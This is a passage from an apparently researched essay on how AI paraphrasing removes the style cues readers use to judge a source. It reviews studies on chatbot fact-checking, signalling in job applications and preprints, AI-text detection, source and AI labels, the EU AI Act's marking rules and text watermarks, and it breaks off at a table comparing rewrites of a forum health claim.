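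Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking AI answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If so, a reader who trusted the neatest answers would do worse than one who ignored their appearance. But the published accounts give no figures for this finding, and length could explain it, because longer answers tend to look more thorough and also contain more claims that could be wrong.

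### When chatbots do better than search results

A model can make up for lost cues by correcting a falsehood before the reader sees it. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that chatbots challenged false stories more often than search results did. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote two questions about each of 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when Russia had carried out the attack.

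The researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. On average, the chatbots debunked the story roughly three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question, and Gemini's answer identified a Russian disinformation campaign as the source of the claim.

The short AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories, but they left the falsehood unchallenged more often than the links below them did. The product mattered as well as the format, since Google's summaries usually debunked the stories and Microsoft Bing's usually didn't.

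The chatbots' advantage probably comes from how they used their sources rather than which ones they chose, because AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at broadly similar rates to search engines. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than from audited data. Readers learn more about the source from that comment than they would have from the source's typeface or tone.

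The AI's choice of sources still matters, though. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story. This may be because some of the stories had little reliable coverage. Morgan Wack, who led the study of the Russian site DC Weekly, has found in separate work that AI tools make more errors when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

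A simple formula shows how correction can outweigh the loss of cues:

share misled = share of falsehoods left unchallenged × share of readers who then believe them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that search results leave 20% of falsehoods unchallenged and that half the readers become suspicious because of how the pages look. The results then mislead 10% of readers. A chatbot that leaves only 10% unchallenged, but whose prose makes just one reader in ten suspicious, misleads 9%. An AI summary that leaves 25% unchallenged and makes equally few readers suspicious misleads 22.5%. Under these assumptions, a model has to make considerably fewer errors than the results page to mislead no more readers.

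NPR measured only whether something in the search results or AI answers challenged the falsehood, and its standard was lenient for both. A results page passed if just one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, even if all the others did and a reader might never open that one. An AI answer could avoid the worst category with a correction that few people would reach. For example, Meta AI's answer attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

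The experiment covered only 15 falsehoods, all known to NewsGuard's fact-checkers, so chatbots may do worse on obscure claims that nobody has investigated. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of its answers counted as failures had included useful context and links. Even so, Caulfield, who once doubted that Google's AI summaries worked as answers, told NPR that AI tools are now a better starting point than ordinary search for unfamiliar subjects.

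### How often people open the sources

Readers could recover many of the missing cues by opening the cited pages, but they seldom do. Agnoli and colleagues, citing a 2025 Pew Research Center study, write that people who see an Overview click fewer ordinary links and rarely check the answer against its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, without making people more satisfied with their searches. These percentages concern ordinary results, so they don't show what share of readers open a cited page.

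Checking an answer thoroughly would also take a long time. The typical Overview in Xu's sample cited eight pages, whereas many people used to look at three to five results. In the health study, a reader who opened the right page would often not have found the statement there, and would have learned little about whether it was true.

Looking up the publisher, as Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers did, is quicker. The Kalamazoo Beacon's home page would have shown its 16 stories about the same candidate. But in Anchor Change's polling of voters who had used or might use AI for political information, 43% said they would use it to check facts. Many of them may treat the chatbot's answer as the check and so have no reason to open the source.

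## What do readers rely on once polished writing takes no effort?

Readers who don't open an answer's sources have to judge it in some other way. Careful writing used to help them do this, partly because it took effort, but AI has removed most of that effort. The clearest evidence of how readers respond comes from the job market, where employers now give less weight to a well-written application and more to the applicant's record. Some readers also try to spot AI prose, but most are bad at it.

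### Costly signals

A costly signal is a feature that carries information because it is harder for a poor source to produce than for a good one. The idea goes back to a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra trust readers give to polished writing is worth 10 to any source, and that polishing costs a good source 4 and a poor one 14. The good source gains 6 by polishing and the poor one would lose 4, so only the good one does it. Readers can then trust polish, as long as this holds:

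cost to a good source < benefit < cost to a poor source

If AI cuts the effort of polishing to 1 for the good source and 2 for the other, the benefit exceeds the effort for both. Both then polish their writing, and readers can't use polish to tell them apart. High effort alone wouldn't help readers either, because if polishing took an effort of 14 for both sources, neither would do it.

A good source might respond by adding even more polish. If costs rise in proportion to polish, slightly more than five times as much would cost the good source just over 5 and the poor source over 10, so the poor source would not follow. Readers could tell the two apart again, but the good source's cost would be higher than the 4 it was before AI. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, derives this kind of escalation in a mathematical model of people who buy AI help to show their ability.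 It could happen with detailed proposals or long reports, but hardly with spelling, which cannot improve once a text has no mistakes.

### Job applications

Tailored job applications lost much of their value as a signal after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024 on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts. They used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the applications from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the job.

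Before ChatGPT, raising an application's score by one standard deviation helped its writer as much as lowering the price by $25.67. By 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth only $14.85. The actual drop was larger because the scores had also become more spread out. The value of a single point fell from about $9.20 to about $3.30.

Tailoring also stopped predicting good work. Before ChatGPT, each extra point in a hired worker's tailoring score was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating, but afterwards there was no measurable relationship. The old link probably came from effort, since workers who spent longer on their applications wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to do the job well. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower tailoring scores.

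Before ChatGPT, employers valued evidence that an applicant had read and understood the job description. They did not reliably pay more for a group of general qualities that included clear English, a professional tone and a mention of relevant skills, so correct grammar was probably not what they were looking for.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by simulating a market in which written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed such a change in real hiring.

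*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the arrival of the site's AI tool more closely, using 5.5 million cover letters for 106,714 jobs between January and September 2023. From 19 April, workers on certain paid plans could generate a letter from the job description with one click, and employers couldn't see who had done so. The researchers measured how much each letter's wording overlapped with the job description. After the launch, the link between this overlap and callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant, weakened by 51%, and the link with job offers weakened by 79%.

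Only 17% of the letters were written with the tool, but they would have made up a much larger share of the well-tailored ones. Suppose that all letters written with the tool are well tailored, and that 20% of the others are. Of 100 letters, the 17 written with the tool and about 17 of the other 83 would be well tailored, so about half of the well-tailored letters an employer saw would come from the tool. Some workers may also have used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

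The tool helped weak writers most, improving the best writers' letters 27% less than the weakest writers'. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall hiring rate or in how often workers completed their jobs. Their study covers the same site as Galdin and Silbert's and an overlapping period, so the two studies confirm each other less strongly than studies of separate markets would.

In the two field experiments of *Labor market signals* (2026), AI also improved weaker cover letters the most, but applicants did not get more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

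Correcting only spelling and grammar may not mislead employers. Cui and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiles and others, on a similar site, with an older tool that mainly fixed such errors. The tool got more people hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them. If the errors had been a sign of poor workers, removing the errors should have left some employers disappointed.

### Research papers

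In research papers, complex writing has gone from a good sign to a bad one, at least where AI helped with the writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The study estimated from the wording of each abstract whether AI had helped write it, then checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

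Papers with longer words and sentences in the abstract were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, and again when they measured promotional language instead of complexity. The two patterns partly cancel out for a reader who can't tell which papers had AI help.

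The reversal doesn't prove that AI hides weak research. Authors with less to report may leave more of the writing to a model, and heavier use may produce more complex abstracts. The detection method also probably misses papers whose authors edit the model's text thoroughly. If those authors are more careful researchers, the method will count some of the best AI-assisted papers as human work and make AI-assisted papers as a group look worse than they are.

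### When AI makes a signal more useful

AI can also make a signal more informative if it helps experts more than novices. Suppose an expert's pitch for a job scores 7 and a novice's scores 4. If AI adds three points to the expert's pitch and one to the novice's, the gap grows from three points to five. If it adds one point to the expert's and three to the novice's, the gap shrinks to one.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) tested this with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or new businesses. Each person wrote about one field they had experience in and one they had none in, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people, who had experience of hiring or investing, gave 6,440 ratings of how likely each writer was to be an expert.

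The paper reports that ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9%, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. Evaluators' uncertainty rose by about 4%, and the logarithm of their squared error rose by the equivalent of about 9%. Their average squared error hardly changed, from 0.304 without ChatGPT to 0.307 with it. Even without ChatGPT, evaluators did worse than if they had answered "50%" every time, which would have scored 0.25.

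The evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher for quality and were slightly worse at telling which writers were experts, but they did not think that more of the writers were experts. Their average estimate was 45% with or without ChatGPT. The researchers had told them which pitches involved ChatGPT, and the evaluators seem to have allowed for it. Readers who don't know that a model has polished a text can't do the same.

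Among writers from countries where English is not a main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices. Evaluators made fewer errors when judging this group on one of the two main measures, and the other showed no reliable difference. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts know the English terms of their field and can steer the model even if their general English is weak.

On a podcast by Benzell and Fradkin, also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill gave a reason why the opposite result may be common. On many tests, plenty of people score near the maximum, so strong candidates have little room to improve. Spelling is an extreme case, because AI can help only people who make mistakes.

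All of these studies concern the quality of people and papers, not the truth of claims. An able programmer can still be wrong about beetroot. Spence's logic would apply to claims only if accurate sources could produce polished writing more easily than inaccurate ones, and there is little reason to expect that. A company selling beetroot capsules could always afford a copywriter. Potthast and colleagues also found that style identified extremely one-sided publishers much better than it identified false articles. AI has therefore probably weakened a signal that worked well in hiring but much less well for judging facts.

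### Reputation and harder evidence

As tailored applications lost value on Freelancer.com, employers put more weight on reputation. Galdin and Silbert found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a worker's reputation score was worth as much to employers as a $27.96 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46.24 cut by 2024. Longer applicant lists may also have contributed. The average job went from 29 applications to 63, and the site ranks applicants mainly by reputation, so busy employers had more reason to look only at the top of the list. Cui and colleagues found a much smaller shift after the AI tool arrived. An applicant's rank became about 5% more predictive of callbacks but no more predictive of offers.

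Reputation is also a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the facts employers could see about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Newcomers have no reputation, and 84% of applicants in the later period had never been hired on the site. Many of them may be excellent, but they have lost an easy way to show it.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that as writing becomes less informative, editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's university, the academic equivalent of reputation. They did not measure whether this has happened. They also suggest that AI reviewers could help, but it isn't clear that these would ignore affiliation. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), an AI reviewer gave papers lower quality scores in every field when the authors appeared to come from less prestigious institutions. *Do large language models scrutinise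 what they review?* (2026) found no such bias in two other models. One model's average scores were 7.44 for papers with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 for those with less prestigious ones and 7.43 for anonymous papers.

Well-known news outlets may benefit when readers become less sure of what they see. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues ran an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. According to Campante's 2025 registration of the trial, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, one group saw three pairs of pictures and guessed which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The other group saw only real pictures and answered questions unrelated to AI.

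The guessing task lowered trust in news, including trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by 0.1 standard deviations. But daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and five months later the readers who had done the task were 1.1% more likely to have kept their subscriptions. People can apparently trust a newspaper less and still use it more if they think the alternatives have become even less trustworthy. The experiment used pictures, so learning about AI prose could have a different effect. The participants also already read an established newspaper, and an unknown outlet might have gained nothing.

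Employers can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily supply. In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. The article also mentions live interviews and tests for valuable jobs. In the ChatGPT experiment, evaluators were willing to pay an average of $39.37 for a background check or market research when a pitch involved ChatGPT, and $37.27 when it did not.

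People reading about health can't put a forum poster through a trial period. The closest substitute is evidence they can check, such as a named clinical trial. Such evidence and reputation both depend on knowing where a claim came from, so neither helps if a model leaves out who made it. Reputation also favours institutions over individuals. A patient who is the first to notice a drug's side effect has no track record and may have little more than a careful description to persuade anyone.

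### Writers working in a second language

AI has greatly helped researchers who write in a second language. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, analysed 1.25 million abstracts that researchers posted between January 2018 and November 2024. After ChatGPT's release, vocabulary became more varied and sentences more complex in every group, but most in papers whose authors all seemed to be non-native English speakers. By the end of the period, these papers had about as varied a vocabulary as those by native speakers and almost the same sentence complexity.

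The researchers had a language model guess each author's background from their name. When they looked up 100 of the authors, 11 of the guesses seemed wrong. Varied vocabulary and complex sentences also don't necessarily make an abstract better. But reviewers who had marked authors down for simpler English now have less reason to, and the quality of someone's English was never good evidence about their research.

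AI users also posted more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that output rose by 43–89% among researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, depending on the preprint archive. Among researchers with European names in English-speaking countries, it rose by 24–46%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because researchers counted as AI users only from their first paper with signs of AI, so the group included only people productive enough to post one.

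If reviewers do start to give more weight to affiliation, some of these gains could disappear. Reviewers might stop marking researchers down for awkward English and instead mark them down for working at a little-known university.

### Prose that sounds like AI

Some readers now treat prose that sounds like AI as a warning sign. This helps them only if they can recognise such prose and it is less reliable than other prose.

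In experiments with older models, people did no better than chance at telling whether a person or a model had written a self-description. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people a total of 7,600 self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50–52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers made little difference, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

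The participants tended to agree, which suggests that they shared mistaken rules. They were 5% more likely to attribute a description to AI if it contained grammatical problems, although such descriptions were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. They were also suspicious of long words and unusual word pairs, but both were more common in the human texts. Many took first-person language and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but these did not help distinguish human from AI texts.

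Nonsensical or repetitive text was a better clue. When Jakesch and colleagues asked other people only to flag these two problems, and then counted every flagged description as AI-generated, they were right 58.8% of the time. The mistaken rules were also easy to exploit. When the researchers selected AI descriptions that fitted those rules, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the descriptions people had written.

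Newer studies report similar results, though not all of them are strong. In the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, which included a much more recent model, people did no better than chance at spotting altered posts. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked people to rate news items on separate scales for whether a person or a machine wrote them and whether they were legitimate or fake. Separating these questions is sensible because both people and machines can write true or false news. Human and machine texts received similar ratings on both scales, and none of the six models stood out.

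However, about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgements were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human texts, too few to rule out a difference of up to a third of a standard deviation. The reported totals are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items would have made at least 5,270 judgements, not 2,318. The paper does not report how well participants separated true items from false ones, so it can't show whether people are any better at spotting falsehoods than at spotting AI text.

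Even a reader who could recognise AI prose perfectly would not know from that whether a text was true. The preprint study suggests that how a text is produced can be related to whether it is true, since complex AI-assisted abstracts tended to belong to weaker papers. But this pattern in academic publishing may not hold for health advice or news, where honest and dishonest writers can use the same models for the same price.

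Suspicion of AI prose would also harm some writers more than others. Dalaman and colleagues found that words typical of AI writing became much more common in abstracts by non-native English speakers than in those by native speakers. Readers who distrust these words would penalise many of the people whom AI has helped to be judged less harshly for their English.

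## Do source labels and AI labels make up for the lost cues?

Source labels show who published a claim or how reliable that publisher is, which readers used to infer from style. AI labels don't replace that information, because they show only that AI wrote or altered the words. A hospital's sound advice might carry an AI label because a model tidied the wording, while the original beetroot post would carry none. Experiments suggest that source labels can help under some conditions, whereas AI labels mostly either change little or make people doubt true and false claims alike.

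### Naming the publisher

Naming a headline's publisher usually makes little difference to how well readers judge whether the headline is true. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed 562 Americans 24 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them true. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, and a third saw a large logo. The three groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. A second experiment, with 1,845 people, compared only the address and the logo and again found no difference.

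This seems to be because readers can often guess from a headline how much they would trust the outlet. Some people rated 60 outlets, and others rated 600 headlines from those outlets without seeing the source. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a final experiment with 2,007 people, the publisher's name affected belief only when the two ratings disagreed. It lowered belief in plausible headlines from distrusted outlets and raised belief in implausible headlines from trusted ones.

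Rewriting should make the first kind of disagreement more common, because it can make a claim from a poor source sound plausible. A simple model shows how much a label might then help:

belief with label = (1 − w) × plausibility + w × trust in the source

Here w is the weight readers give to the source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is 0.3 and a reader's trust in the health forum is 20 out of 100. If the raw beetroot post has a plausibility of 25, naming the forum lowers belief to 23.5. If polishing raises the plausibility to 45, naming the forum lowers belief to 37.5. The label lowers belief by 7.5 points for the polished version and 1.5 for the raw one, but belief in the polished version is still 14 points higher than in the raw post with the same label. In this model, a label completely cancels the effect of polishing only if readers ignore the text and judge by the source alone.

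Lowering belief in plausible claims from distrusted outlets can lead readers to doubt true ones. When Dias and colleagues checked 120 plausible headlines from such outlets, 65 were entirely true, 34 contained a falsehood and 21 could not be settled. They concluded that emphasising publishers could be counterproductive. But these headlines seemed plausible in their original wording. Polishing would also make some implausible-sounding claims seem plausible, and a larger share of those are probably false, so labels might be more useful for rewritten text than this sample suggests.

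### Rating the source

A publisher's name helps only readers who know something about the publisher. Few people would know whether an account called "DogPerson" is reliable, but a rating might help them judge. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024) tested such ratings with 415 Americans in a simulated social network. Participants saw 80 posts, half of them true, from invented accounts. Some participants also saw a badge on each account with a credibility score from 0 to 100.

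People who saw the badges believed more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones. The badges were only a rough guide, with an average score of 55 for true posts and 42 for false ones. Given one true post and one false post, a reader who trusted the one with the higher score would be right about 65% of the time.

The scores may not have been the only cause of the improvement. Comments under every post accurately confirmed or refuted its claim, and participants had their own badges, which tended to lose points when they liked or shared a falsehood. They may have read the comments more carefully to protect their own scores. Prike and colleagues suspect that the badges worked partly by making people think harder about accuracy.

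Source ratings had no detectable average effect in a large field experiment. For *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues encouraged a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension puts a green shield beside sites that score at least 60 out of 100 on nine journalistic criteria and a red shield beside lower-scoring sites. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people twice, about three weeks apart, and 968 of them also shared their browsing records.

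The shields did not measurably change how much unreliable news people read, or their belief in ten popular claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The differences in belief were smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. One reason may be that most people had little need for the warnings and little chance to see them. More than 65% of those who shared their browsing records had not visited a single unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment, and the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where the shields would have appeared. The survey also presented the ten claims without shields, so it tested whether the extension changed people's general beliefs, not whether a red shield makes the claim beside it less believable.

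The labels may have helped the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets. The average reliability of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the extension worked and by 8.6% in the two weeks after its free version stopped showing ratings. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these people had gradually learned which sites to avoid. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and it covers only about 97 people, so chance could also explain the benefit and its growth after the labels disappeared.

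The three studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Naming the outlet adds little when readers can already identify it from the headline, and a rating adds little for people who rarely see unreliable sources. Neither condition applied in Prike's study, where participants didn't know the accounts and half the posts were false. Someone reading an AI paraphrase of an anonymous forum post is in a similar position, but usually without accurate comments underneath.

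### AI labels on headlines

AI labels make readers slightly more sceptical of headlines without helping them tell true ones from false ones. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two experiments. In the first, nearly 2,000 Americans rated the accuracy of 16 news headlines written by either people or ChatGPT. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines. Human-written headlines also lost credibility when the researchers labelled them as AI-generated. Labelling false headlines as false had a larger effect, lowering their perceived accuracy by 0.58 points.

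Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human-written headlines for the same stories, so the label roughly cancelled this average advantage. Cancelling it doesn't help readers tell which stories are true. The advantage also may not have come from style alone, because ChatGPT had the full article and may have included different details.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested what readers take the label to mean. Some participants learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered their ratings by about as much as it did for people who got no explanation, which suggests that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. The label had no measurable effect on participants who learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity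 and adapted its style.

Readers who knew that AI had improved a text's clarity and style did not lower their ratings, even though these edits remove the style cues. This suggests that AI labels may not make up for the lost cues. The readers' response was partly reasonable because the explanation also mentioned a human journalist, but a forum post polished by the same model would have no journalist behind it.

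Listing sources can reduce the distrust that an AI label causes. Altay and Gilardi describe an experiment by Toff and Simon in which Americans found full news articles less trustworthy when they were labeled as AI-generated. The drop in trust was much smaller when readers also saw a list of the sources the AI had used.

### AI labels on arguments

Labels seem to matter even less when people read a full argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages supporting four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

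The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). The label probably removed at most about a sixth of the effect. It also did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was, although 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed the label.

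The label may have had less effect in this experiment because the researchers described the AI as an expert, which could have reassured people, and chose policies on which few participants had strong views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports conflicting results. In one experiment, people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. In another, this effect was minimal when the messages suited the reader's personality.

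Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also found little effect. They showed people the same answers to nine questions, presented either as AI answers or as ordinary search results. Average trust differed by only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, and one of the paper's checks suggests the difference could be due to chance. People were somewhat less willing to share the answers when they thought AI had written them.

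All three research teams collected their data in 2023 or 2024, and reactions may change as people get used to AI text. In the 2026 news experiment by Khatiwada and colleagues, trust fell slightly after disclosure. This suggests that the penalty persists but is not large, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of a label.

### Links and citations

A citation is a source label that readers can follow, but it can also work as a style cue, because links make an answer look well researched even if nobody opens them. In Li and Aral's main experiment, with 4,927 Americans, adding links to AI answers raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Participants trusted answers with a bad link 0.02 points less than answers with only valid links, a difference that could easily be chance.

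According to the abstract, links raise trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated, but the researchers tested this by replacing only one link per answer, in seven of the nine answers, without changing the text. Five of the new links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. The experiment shows that people overlook one bad link among good ones, but it didn't test whether they would trust an answer in which every link was bad. People spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had links, but this did not seem to help them notice the bad ones.

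Readers are more likely to notice when all the citations are wrong. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones.

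Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. "Checking" meant moving the mouse over a number to see the web address, so this figure overstates how many they investigated. When people checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 out of 10, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. People trusted answers less when they checked the citations, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

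Marking individual claims may work better than a list of links. Li and Aral highlighted some sentences in orange, which meant that Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. In some answers, they also highlighted sentences in green, which meant that Google had found similar content. Answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower for trust than answers with both colours. Li and Aral report that both versions lowered trust, but if each appeared in about half of the answers, their averages imply that the two-colour version had almost no effect. Readers may therefore respond to what the highlights mean, not just to their presence. The experiment did not measure whether the highlights helped readers tell true claims from false ones.

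### Remembering the claim and forgetting the source

Even a label that works at first may lose its effect, because people can remember a claim without recalling where it came from. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Psychologists call a distrusted source's delayed gain in influence the sleeper effect.

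In a similar experiment in 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the source three weeks later, and for them the more credible source was again more persuasive. People apparently still had some memory of the source but no longer connected it with the claim. If so, a label seen once protects readers less than one that appears every time the claim does.

The sleeper effect doesn't always occur. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it was stronger when the arguments were initially persuasive and when people learned of the source's flaws after reading the message. AI answers usually put a citation after the claim it supports, which may make the citation less effective as a warning. However, most of these experiments gave people outright reasons to distrust the source, and a link to an unfamiliar forum is a milder warning.

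A warning may also make a false claim more familiar by repeating it. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2017) argue in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* that articles listing myths beside facts can reinforce the myths this way. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this effect, so it is a weak reason to avoid corrections, but a better reason not to rely on readers to remember the warning along with the claim. Prike's badges still affected belief when the claims reappeared without them, but this was tested within a single session of about 25 minutes.

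### What European law requires

The European Union now requires AI labels for some text, but not source labels. The rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers, which use the systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

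A later regulation postponed one of these duties. According to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported the change on the day the deadline arrived. The marking duty now covers old systems as well as new ones.

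Article 50's exemptions cover much of the rewriting that removes style cues. Providers don't have to mark output if the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the input or its meaning. A faithful paraphrase of the beetroot post might be exempt, even though it would remove every misspelling and capital. Publishers don't have to disclose AI text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026) lists four ways publishers may avoid the labels. Someone who uses AI to polish a personal post doesn't count as a deployer, so the disclosure rule doesn't apply to them.

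A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for combining several marking techniques, including signed metadata and invisible watermarks, because none is reliable enough alone. These marks are meant to be read by software, and Ball objects that most people have no access to the detectors. Readers could therefore receive a properly marked text without learning anything from the mark.

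### Signed metadata

Signed metadata could in principle record where a text came from. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the author and date, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and recalculate the hash to check that the text is unchanged.

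The record is usually attached to a file or web page, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a chat window. Even if the record were copied too, a paraphrase would have a different hash and the check would fail. An AI system could sign a new record that lists the original as a source, but this works only if every later program and website keeps that record. A valid signature also doesn't make a claim true, since a supplement company can sign its advertisements.

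### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose by copying, because it consists of a pattern in the choice of words. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding words divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each new word. The model then slightly favours green words. A reader doesn't notice, but a detector with the key can count them:

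z = (green words − g × all words) / √(all words × g × (1 − g))

Here g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and z measures how far the count exceeds chance. If g is 0.5 and 130 of 200 words are green, z is 4.24, which would happen by chance only about once in 90,000 texts. (In practice the detector counts tokens, which can be parts of words.)

Short passages give much less evidence. The faithful beetroot rewrite has 15 words, and with the same share of green words its z would be only about 1.2, far too low to show that AI wrote it. Rewriting can also destroy the pattern, because another model or a person will choose different words. Companies use various designs. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts had rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

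A watermark of this kind identifies the generator, not the original source, however well it survives. The pattern depends on the model's key and the words it has just written, so it doesn't record whether the information came from a hospital or a forum. If the same model produced longer versions of both beetroot rewrites, a detector would flag both the faithful one and the misleading one.

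## Should a model keep, smooth or describe the style of its source?

Unlike a watermark, a model that paraphrases a forum post can tell readers that the claim came from a forum, because the post is part of its input. The model can quote the post, imitate its style, smooth it, or smooth it and add a description of the source. Adding a description seems the best default when readers haven't seen the source, but the right choice depends on what the user asked for.

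### Four versions of the beetroot post

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "MY DOCTOR WONT TELL YOU THIS!! i stoped my bp meds after 2 weeks of beetroot, never felt better" | 19 |
| Paraphrase in the same register | MY DOC KEEPS THIS QUIET!! came off my bp tablets after a fortnight on beetroot, feel better than ever | 19 |
| Neutral paraphrase | One person reports stopping blood pressure medication after two weeks of beetroot and feeling well. | 15 |
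| Neutral paraphrase with a description | An anonymous forum user, giving no evidence, reports stopping blood pressure medication after two weeks of beetroot and feeling well. | 20 |

The quotation keeps every style cue in the wording, along with the claim about the doctor, but leaves out the forum's layout, the date and the replies. It is also the hardest version to read, especially for someone who doesn't know what "bp meds" are, and an answer that quoted eight sources would keep switching between writing styles.

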